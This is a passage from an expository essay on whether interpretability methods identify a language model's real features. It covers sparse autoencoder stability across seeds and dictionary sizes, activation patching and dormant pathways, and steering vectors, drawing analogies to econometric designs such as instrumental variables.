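The last restriction can prevent the encoder from finding an exact reconstruction that the dictionary allows. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the encoder scores each direction by its overlap with the activation. For the activation (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.83. With k = 2, the encoder keeps 3 and 2.83, and the decoder returns (5, 2) because the two directions overlap and their common part is counted twice. Values of 2 and 1.41 on the same two directions would have given (3, 1) exactly. A trained encoder can learn better weights than these, but it still has to compute all its values in one pass.

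*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on when two training runs will converge on the same features. They will do so if they share an objective, have enough data and come close to the best attainable solution, and if all the best solutions contain the same features. The first three conditions concern design, sample size and search, respectively, and only the last concerns identification. When runs disagree, most experiments cannot show which condition failed.

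### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had about 33,000 dictionary entries and received the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

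Dictionary entries have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the encoders' vectors and once for the decoders', and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. Two runs on the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

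A feature can make good sense to a reader and still depend on the seed. One feature found in only one run was active on abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and a short description was enough to predict fairly accurately where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, assesses feature recovery separately from whether people can interpret or use the features.

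Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result, also on Pythia-160M, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. After pairing the dictionary entries, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between decoder directions for TopK autoencoders. Their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and for each design they reported results from the settings that gave the most agreement. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than autoencoders with the older penalty, whereas Song and colleagues found it among the most consistent designs, so the ranking may depend on tuning.

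Similarity varied widely around the average of 0.80. Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent features recurred in every run and the rarest in none.

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of the features had a close match in the reference, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference's with 5 million tokens, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

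Other disagreements between runs would remain no matter how much data the researcher had. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), simulated activations built from 100 true features, with 80 spread across the whole space and 20 in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. A plane has only two independent directions, so the 20 features break Hillar and Sommer's condition that different sparse codes must produce different activations. The directions that the runs found for these features still lay in similar subspaces.

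Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features in language models arise in the same way. If they are right, the subspace is identified but the directions inside it are not. A researcher could then report the subspace as a partially identified answer, rather than present one run's arbitrary choice of directions as a finding.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, so adding the entry counted it twice.

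Small dictionaries leave out some of what larger ones capture. Doubling one dictionary from 768 to 1,536 entries produced 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder did noticeably worse on text where that entry was active than on other text.

Larger dictionaries also contained entries that each resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations, such as a single entry for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square". Like the entry for French legal documents, these combinations make the codes sparser.

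To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one trained dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

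This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the features of large ones are compounds. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and it assumed sparsity, as the first did. A network could also place its direction for Einstein close to those for science and Germany and still use it as a single variable.

### Too few active features

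*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the sparsity level is an identifying restriction, and that a wrong value produces wrong features. Researchers have usually chosen the level by preference, accepting somewhat worse reconstruction for a sparser code.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur together in half the inputs and alone in a quarter each, and k is 1. With the true directions, the autoencoder reconstructs a lone feature perfectly but loses one of the two whenever both occur, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs and 0.5 on average. Tilting each direction 30 degrees towards the other lowers the error to 0.13 when both features occur and raises it to 0.25 when only one does, so the average drops to 0.19. The wrong directions reconstruct the data better, so training moves towards them.

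Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in simulations with known features. In one simulation, an average of two out of five features were active at a time, and an autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five exactly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct answer, the autoencoder moved away from it, mixing part of one feature into the other four, which tended to occur with it. When that feature tended *not* to occur with the others, training mixed in a negative part of it instead. In a language model, the autoencoder's feature for French poetry could similarly include a negative component of the feature for Harry Potter.

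A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point would not help. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many of its entries were correct.

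Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. If that level is too low, a wrong dictionary will score better than the true one. This is a worse problem than observational equivalence, in which the two would score equally well.

The true L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions, which increases when entries contain parts of the same features. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and the autoencoders were best at locating labelled concepts at around that L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

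They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, because the curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range. There may be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some entries on Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

### What the recovery proofs cover

Two papers from June 2025 analyse when training finds the true features. Chen and colleagues, whose argument for non-negative codes came up earlier, assume that activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of true features. Their new method controls sparsity by giving each entry of the code a target for how often it should be active. The algorithm lowers an entry's offset if the entry is active too often and raises it if the entry is almost never active. The autoencoder's other parameters are trained only to reconstruct the activations.

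Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this algorithm recovers every true feature if the data come from their model of the data and meet further conditions. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a method of training sparse autoencoders. In practice, they split the entries into groups and give each group half the target of the previous one, so that some groups can learn common features and others rare ones. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, this version learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK did, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This result fits the theory, but the theorem applies to the language model only if its activations fit the assumed model of the data.

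Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, where they derive the best possible autoencoder for a network with more features than dimensions. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The best autoencoder has the right three directions but returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third appears to be absent.

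Cui and colleagues show that the autoencoder recovers the strengths correctly in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together, which is a much stricter requirement than ordinary sparsity. But their example may not show a fault in the autoencoder, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation. The network had already lost information that was in the input, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases from that activation alone.

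### The same dictionary with different codes

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. For example, a dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can express the activation (3, 1) as 3 of the first direction plus 1 of the second, or as 2 of the first plus 1.41 of the third. Both codes are exact and non-negative, and each uses two entries. Two autoencoders with the same dictionary could therefore assign different features to the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different entries on some inputs.

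A classical condition rules this out by requiring every small set of directions to be nearly perpendicular, but nobody can check all the sets in a dictionary with thousands of entries. Nelson and colleagues check only the sets that occur. For two inputs, let S contain every entry that is active on either of them. Their condition requires

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every code z that uses only entries in S, where D is the dictionary and δ is small. In other words, the reconstruction must be about as long as the code. In the three-direction dictionary, the code (1, 1, −1.41) has length 2 but reconstructs to zero, so the condition fails as soon as all three entries appear in S.

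They prove that if two autoencoders meet this condition, reconstruct well and have codes that vary enough, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same apart from order and sign. The remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. This condition is more useful than most of its kind because researchers can estimate how far a trained dictionary is from meeting it.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the autoencoder in three steps. They allowed negative codes, added a penalty for violating the condition, and replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table gives the agreement between runs on simulated data and on Pythia-160M. Code overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

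| Autoencoder | Simulated: code overlap | Simulated: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| With negative codes | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With penalty added | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

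With the full set of changes, runs agree almost perfectly on simulated data. On Pythia, the same autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Another possible explanation is that the simulated data came from a true sparse dictionary, while the language model's activations may not have. Allowing negative codes helped in both settings. Ordinary TopK was at a disadvantage on the simulated data because the features were designed to take both signs, but Pythia was not designed that way.

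### Constrained dictionaries and paired inputs

Another way to get stable answers is to restrict the directions themselves. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel and colleagues, 2025) requires each dictionary direction to lie in the convex hull of the data, so each must be a weighted average of real activations. In vision models, this method separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. According to Nelson and colleagues, the constraint makes the dictionary more stable, but Song and colleagues caution that it may limit what the dictionary can represent. Any sufficiently tight constraint will make runs agree, so agreement alone does not show that the features are identified. This constraint could also exclude real features, because a feature that never occurs without others may well point outside the hull.

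In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) look for more informative inputs instead, training an autoencoder on the difference between the activations of two texts. For example, one text might describe a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the other an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shape and the object, which are the same in both, and leaves the changes in three concepts (attractiveness, colour and finish). The method doesn't require anyone to label the concepts or identify which ones changed.

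If the network encodes concepts linearly, the change in the activation is a matrix A times the change in the concepts. Accurate reconstruction alone determines the concept changes only up to mixing by an invertible matrix. But if the pairs are varied enough, every mixing except reordering and rescaling makes the recovered changes less sparse on average. For this to hold, the pairs that leave any given concept fixed must together change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. The proof also requires the directions of the changing concepts to be linearly independent and sets the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes.

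Of these methods, this one comes closest to a research design. A researcher who chooses or writes the pairs can give a reason to believe that some concepts stay the same within each pair. As in difference-in-differences, subtraction removes whatever is constant. But the method can't separate two concepts that change together in every pair, and well-chosen texts do not show that the network encodes their concepts linearly.

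### Features that persist

The strongest positive evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the network has a true dictionary of M features, with at most K active on any input. Unlike Hillar and Sommer, they compare this dictionary with others of any size. If every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in their strengths, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K on some inputs. They call a dictionary efficient if it beats either limit or matches both M and K, and they prove that only the true dictionary is efficient. A larger dictionary that also uses up to K features per input is still possible.

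Real dictionaries probably have too few entries to represent every feature, and they only approximate the activations. A second theorem covers such dictionaries, provided that K is set correctly and no two features always occur together. Under these conditions, a good dictionary with m entries recovers any feature whose frequency is greater than a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features, although dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

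Peng and colleagues derived three predictions. Many features of small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts, and large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the more specific features they cover. They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries and a similarity threshold of 0.7.

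About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis of the same collections gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent, so similarity between the texts alone doesn't explain the shared features. The third prediction also held for spelling, geography and biological species. In one case, the feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at larger sizes. This drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more active features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low sparsity settings.

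These results can be consistent with the experiments with random seeds because the percentages refer to different groups of features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries could both contain all of these and still share only 30 per cent of their features. The features that persist are also mostly the common ones, which were the most stable in the earlier work. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test, which required both the encoder and the decoder to match.

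The conflict with Leask and colleagues is sharper. They found more combined features in larger dictionaries, whereas Peng and colleagues expect combinations to separate as dictionaries grow. Different sparsity settings may explain the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' autoencoders had between 35 and 44 active entries at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 in their main experiments. When so few entries are active, a large dictionary benefits more from having single entries for combinations like "blue square".

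The type of model may also matter. The instability results come from the inner layers of a model that generates text, and Peng and colleagues did not test such layers. An embedding model's output vector is meant to summarise a text's content, so it is a more promising place to find a sparse list of topics than a layer in the middle of a longer computation.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the network's variables

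Agreement means that separate training runs produce the same dictionary and codes, and recovery means that the dictionary's directions and codes match the variables the network computes with. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite for recovery, since two different dictionaries cannot both be the true one. If two runs each find a direction within 10 degrees of the true one, the two directions are at most 20 degrees apart. A pair that only just meets the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for counting as shared is about 45 degrees apart, so at least one of its directions must be at least 22 degrees from the true one.

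Dictionaries with more entries than there are true features are an exception. Song and colleagues simulated 80 true features and trained dictionaries of 160 entries. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between whole dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77, because each run had found nearly all the true features and filled the remaining entries differently. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary for an entire dictionary to be correct, but not for a dictionary to contain the correct features. A researcher who didn't know the true features would have to guess which entries were correct, and the obvious candidates are the ones that recur across runs.

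Runs can agree without recovering the true features, because they all have the same restrictions. For example, principal component analysis normally returns the same directions, apart from their signs, when it is run twice on the same activations, because it requires the directions to be perpendicular and ranks them by variance. This agreement doesn't show that the network computes with its principal components. Similarly, when a sparse autoencoder's L0 is too low, the mixed features have a lower error than the true ones, so better training and more data can bring every run closer to the same wrong answer, as more harvests did with the demand slope.

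Choosing settings by how well runs agree can make recovery worse. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, runs shared fewer features when k was higher, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think k is usually too low. A researcher who lowered k until the runs agreed might get features that recur across runs but are mixtures of the true ones.

Peng and colleagues' persistent features survived changes in dictionary size and training text, which is a harder test than changing the seed. But all of those dictionaries came from one-pass encoders with non-negative, sparse codes. If that restriction is wrong for the network, it is wrong in the same way for dictionaries of 4,096 and 131,072 entries, so persistence across sizes doesn't test it.

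## What interventions on a network identify

Sparse autoencoders learn from activations as the network produces them, but a researcher can also change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Random assignment gave economists some of their most defensible results. Experiments on activations give even better evidence about the effect of the change itself, because a researcher can run the network on the same input with and without the change. Claims about what a part of the network represents need a further assumption, much like an exclusion restriction.

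### The effect of an edit

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with values from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

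Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe such experiments as measuring an indirect effect. Let x be the prompt, m a number calculated from the output, such as the probability of "Rome", and z the component's activation, which is normally z₁. The researcher replaces it with z₂. Then

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" means that she sets the value herself. The estimand is usually the average of this difference over a set of prompts. It depends on her choice of component, output measure, prompts and replacement value.

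Once the researcher has made these choices, the effect is identified almost by construction. A network can process the same prompt with and without the intervention, and the difference between the results is the effect for that prompt, whereas the draft lottery could not show the effect on any one man. This comparison requires no control group and no assumption about parallel trends. The average effect is uncertain only because she has a limited sample of prompts, though it may not hold for other kinds of prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn, for example, that an edit that changes how often a model refuses harmful requests may not work against new jailbreaks.

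Researchers face the economist's problem again when they cannot practically repeat the case, as with changes to training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), by Pietro Lesci and colleagues, uses difference-in-differences to measure how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of that text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), also by Lesci and colleagues, uses regression discontinuity. The software that splits text into tokens ranks candidate word pieces and keeps those above a cut-off, so the paper compares pieces just above the cut-off with pieces just below it. In a small model, having a piece in the vocabulary could make its characters up to 17 times more probable. Both papers apply econometric designs to language models, but they study the models' behaviour and make no claim about what the models represent.

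The replacement value is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. Mueller and colleagues list three common options: the value from another input, often one with the opposite answer; the average over many inputs; and zero. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two components, P and Q. P is 5 on every prompt. Q is 1 on the prompt under study, −1 on a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 on average.

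| Replacement value | Fall in output from replacing P | Fall in output from replacing Q |
|---|---|---|
| From the opposite prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Average over prompts | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 5 | 1 |

All six numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Zeroing a component shows whether the network depends on that component having its usual value, and by this measure P matters most. Replacing the component's value with its value from the opposite prompt shows whether it carries the difference between the two prompts, and only Q does. Deaton complained that economists let the convenience of an instrument determine their estimand. A researcher who picks a replacement value out of habit similarly lets habit determine what the experiment estimates.

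### From the edit to the concept

Suppose patching the component did change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The component might carry the city, the country (from which later layers work out the capital), or the landmark's identity (from which they look up the city). All three would produce "Paris". Asking when the Colosseum was completed could help separate them. The same edit should change that answer if the component carries the landmark's identity, but not if it carries only the city.

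To conclude that the component carries a concept X, the researcher needs the edit to change the output only by changing X. If the output is 2X + W and the edit raises both X and some other quantity W by 1, the output rises by 3. Attributing all of this to X overstates its effect by half. The problem is similar to the one in the draft lottery, where eligibility could affect earnings through college as well as through military service:

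| Instrumental variables in the draft lottery | Activation patching | Support for it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument: eligibility for the draft | The edit | The researcher chooses it |
| Treatment: military service | The value of X that later layers use | Cannot be read without a theory of how the network encodes X |
| Outcome: earnings | The output measure | The researcher calculates it |
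| Independence: the draw is unrelated to the men's prospects | The edit is unrelated to anything else about the run | Holds by construction |
| Relevance: eligibility changes who serves | The edit changes X | Depends on the same theory of encoding |
| Exclusion: eligibility affects earnings only through service | The edit affects the output only through X | Needs a separate defence |
| Monotonicity: eligibility keeps nobody out of the army | The edit never moves X the wrong way | Depends on the theory of encoding |

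This is an analogy, not an established method. Lin and Liu come closest to it with their assumption that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, which they call pathway exclusivity. But they say explicitly that they are borrowing economists' habit of stating assumptions, not instrumental variables. Bahadori and Heckerman do use instrumental variables in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2021), but for a different problem. They explain a model's predictions using human-labelled concepts, which can be correlated with confounding information in the input. Their two-stage regression is meant to remove that information. It does not test whether an edit to an activation works only through the intended concept.

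The analogy is weakest in the second row. Economists had records of who served in the army, so they could divide the effect on earnings by the effect on service. Patching gives only the numerator of that ratio, because nobody has an independent record of how much X changed. A probe could estimate the change, but it might measure a quantity that later layers don't use.

### A dormant pathway

Exclusion is especially hard to defend when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the distances that activations A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B changes activation B to

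B + (p_A − p_B)v,

which leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. Makelov and colleagues show that this can produce the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The third unit therefore carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is zero on every input but changing it would affect the output.

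Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run with input 5. Replacing the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This edit takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and adds half of it to the dormant unit. But replacing the first two units entirely gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1. The edit along the sum works only because it changes the sum of the two units without changing the difference between them. The intervention itself activates the extra route to the outcome, as with men who stayed in college to avoid the draft.

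Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete a sentence with the right name. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave milk to somebody, the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, a block between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues found a direction inside that MLP using alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output. They found another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

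A matrix compresses the 3,072 numbers in the MLP's hidden layer to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions and patched along the rest. They measured the percentage fall in the log-odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100 per cent the average log-odds are zero, and above that the model tends to give the repeated name the higher probability.

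| What the researchers patched | Fall in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction within that layer removes almost half of that preference. Most of this direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part, which doesn't affect the layer's output, is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal, so the method can also find directions that don't rely mainly on a disconnected part.

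In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that even the correct direction in the tiny network would fail the test. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly in the space that has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the full effect.

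However, this figure depends on the vector being shorter than 1. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, because its remaining part points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output, but it can in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the disconnected part is removed.

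Wu and colleagues also say that changing 4.2 per cent of answers is a failure to find anything, because they often see much higher rates, such as about 85 per cent in another study. They add that the log-odds measure can exaggerate an effect. If an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50 per cent, although the model's answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 starts much further from a tie, with average log-odds of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent fall in the log-odds reduces the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would change the answer.

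The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues patched facts about landmarks and other subjects. They optimised each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a route the network uses. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a discovery about how the network distributes information. Rejecting edits that produce unnatural activations does not help, because no input to the tiny network produces either (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5). Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the correct one, so calling them "misleading" and "correct" depends on treating the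 three hidden units as the network's real parts. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. Makelov and colleagues therefore have a better reason to reject the MLP direction there, but that reason comes from knowledge of the network and from Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments, because the change in output alone could not justify rejecting it.

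### Components that compensate

Redundancy can cause the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when a researcher disables one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function instead. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the component did little.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, and head B adds 2.5 if A is disabled and nothing otherwise. Disabling A then lowers the log-odds by only 0.5. If the researcher also holds B's contribution at its usual value of zero, disabling A lowers the log-odds by 3. The drop of 0.5 is the total effect of disabling A, which someone trying to remove a behaviour needs to know. The drop of 3 is what A contributes when the network is running normally.

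Economists also distinguish an intervention's direct effect from the adjustments that follow it, but they can seldom hold those adjustments fixed. Keane's day-care estimate included the ways mothers adjusted their time and spending. An interpretability researcher can freeze any component, but to isolate the direct effect she has to know which components compensate, or freeze everything outside the path she is studying.

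Testing components one at a time can also miss information that several of them share. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment on the attention heads in layer 8, optimising a direction for each head separately. None of these directions changed any answers, although a direction in the heads' combined output changed about 48 per cent. Even the two heads that Wang and colleagues had considered most important changed fewer than 20 per cent together. Single heads may still have had some effect, because a count of changed answers ignores smaller shifts in probability. But a researcher who relied on the single-head counts would conclude that no head carried the position. Testing every group of heads would avoid this mistake, but even a layer with 12 heads has 4,095 groups.

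### Steering vectors

Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of copying a value from another prompt. To obtain a steering vector for politeness, researchers usually average the activations on prompts that ask for polite text and subtract the average on prompts that ask for rude text. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the model's outputs cannot identify such a vector, because infinitely many others have the same effect.

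Their main argument concerns small changes. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output score responds to each number in the activation. Adding a vector v changes the output scores by approximately Jv. If another vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The argument is valid if such a v₀ exists.

Let J be the Jacobian of the output with respect to a layer's activations. In the hidden layer of GPT-2's MLP, some nonzero vector v₀ must satisfy Jv₀ = 0, because 3,072 numbers feed into only 768. But Venkatesh and Kurapath steer a layer with about 4,000 numbers, which feeds into scores for about 50,000 tokens. They acknowledge that J could then have full column rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Jv₀ = 0. They expect the rank to be much lower in practice, but do not measure it. J also changes from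 prompt to prompt, so the same v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt.

They examine how activations vary across 200 prompts, but this does not show what later layers ignore. The second unit in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network never varies, yet changing it has the largest effect on the output.

In a second argument, a matrix A mixes the activations and the next layer's weights are changed to compensate. Steering this altered network with Av has the same effect as steering the original with v. But this does not make v and Av interchangeable in one fixed network, and Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that only the null-space argument applies there.

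They tested their conclusion on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They added a random perpendicular direction to each vector and compared the texts the models wrote with the original and altered vectors. Scores based on word lists and style differed by an average of only 0.05 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the model, trait and number of random directions.

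This may be partly because the altered vector was almost the same as the original. The added direction had a length of 1, so it would turn a steering vector of length 10, for example, by less than 6 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath also say they kept the overall length about the same, which is possible only if a perpendicular addition is small compared with the vector.

It is also unclear whether the steering worked. Texts steered with the perpendicular direction alone scored between 95.6 and 101.5 per cent as high as texts steered with the original vector. It is much more likely that the original vectors barely changed the scores than that a random direction is as good as they are at making text polite, formal or humorous. Comparing steered with unsteered text would settle the matter, but the paper's tables do not include that comparison.

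Other results count against the null-space explanation. Vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length moved the model's output scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering did, whereas vectors in the null space would not have moved them at all. In an experiment with several kinds of prompt, the original and altered vectors differed by 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, which is too much to call them equivalent in every case.

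A weaker version of the claim is still true. Suppose a politeness score depends only on the first number in a two-number activation. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) raises the score equally, so the score can't show which vector is the politeness direction. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a single score of this kind would leave 4,095 dimensions undetermined. But (1, 5) may also change the topic or the grammar, which a researcher can detect by examining all the output scores on many prompts. The size of the equivalence class therefore depends on how much of the output she measures. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest narrowing the class by assuming independence or sparsity, or by combining evidence from several layers or kinds of prompt, but they do not test whether any of these works.

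### Causal effects and general concepts

Even when editing a component has a large and repeatable effect, the component may represent something narrower than the concept the researcher attributes to it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small" should answer "clean" with "dirty". They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms and translation, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

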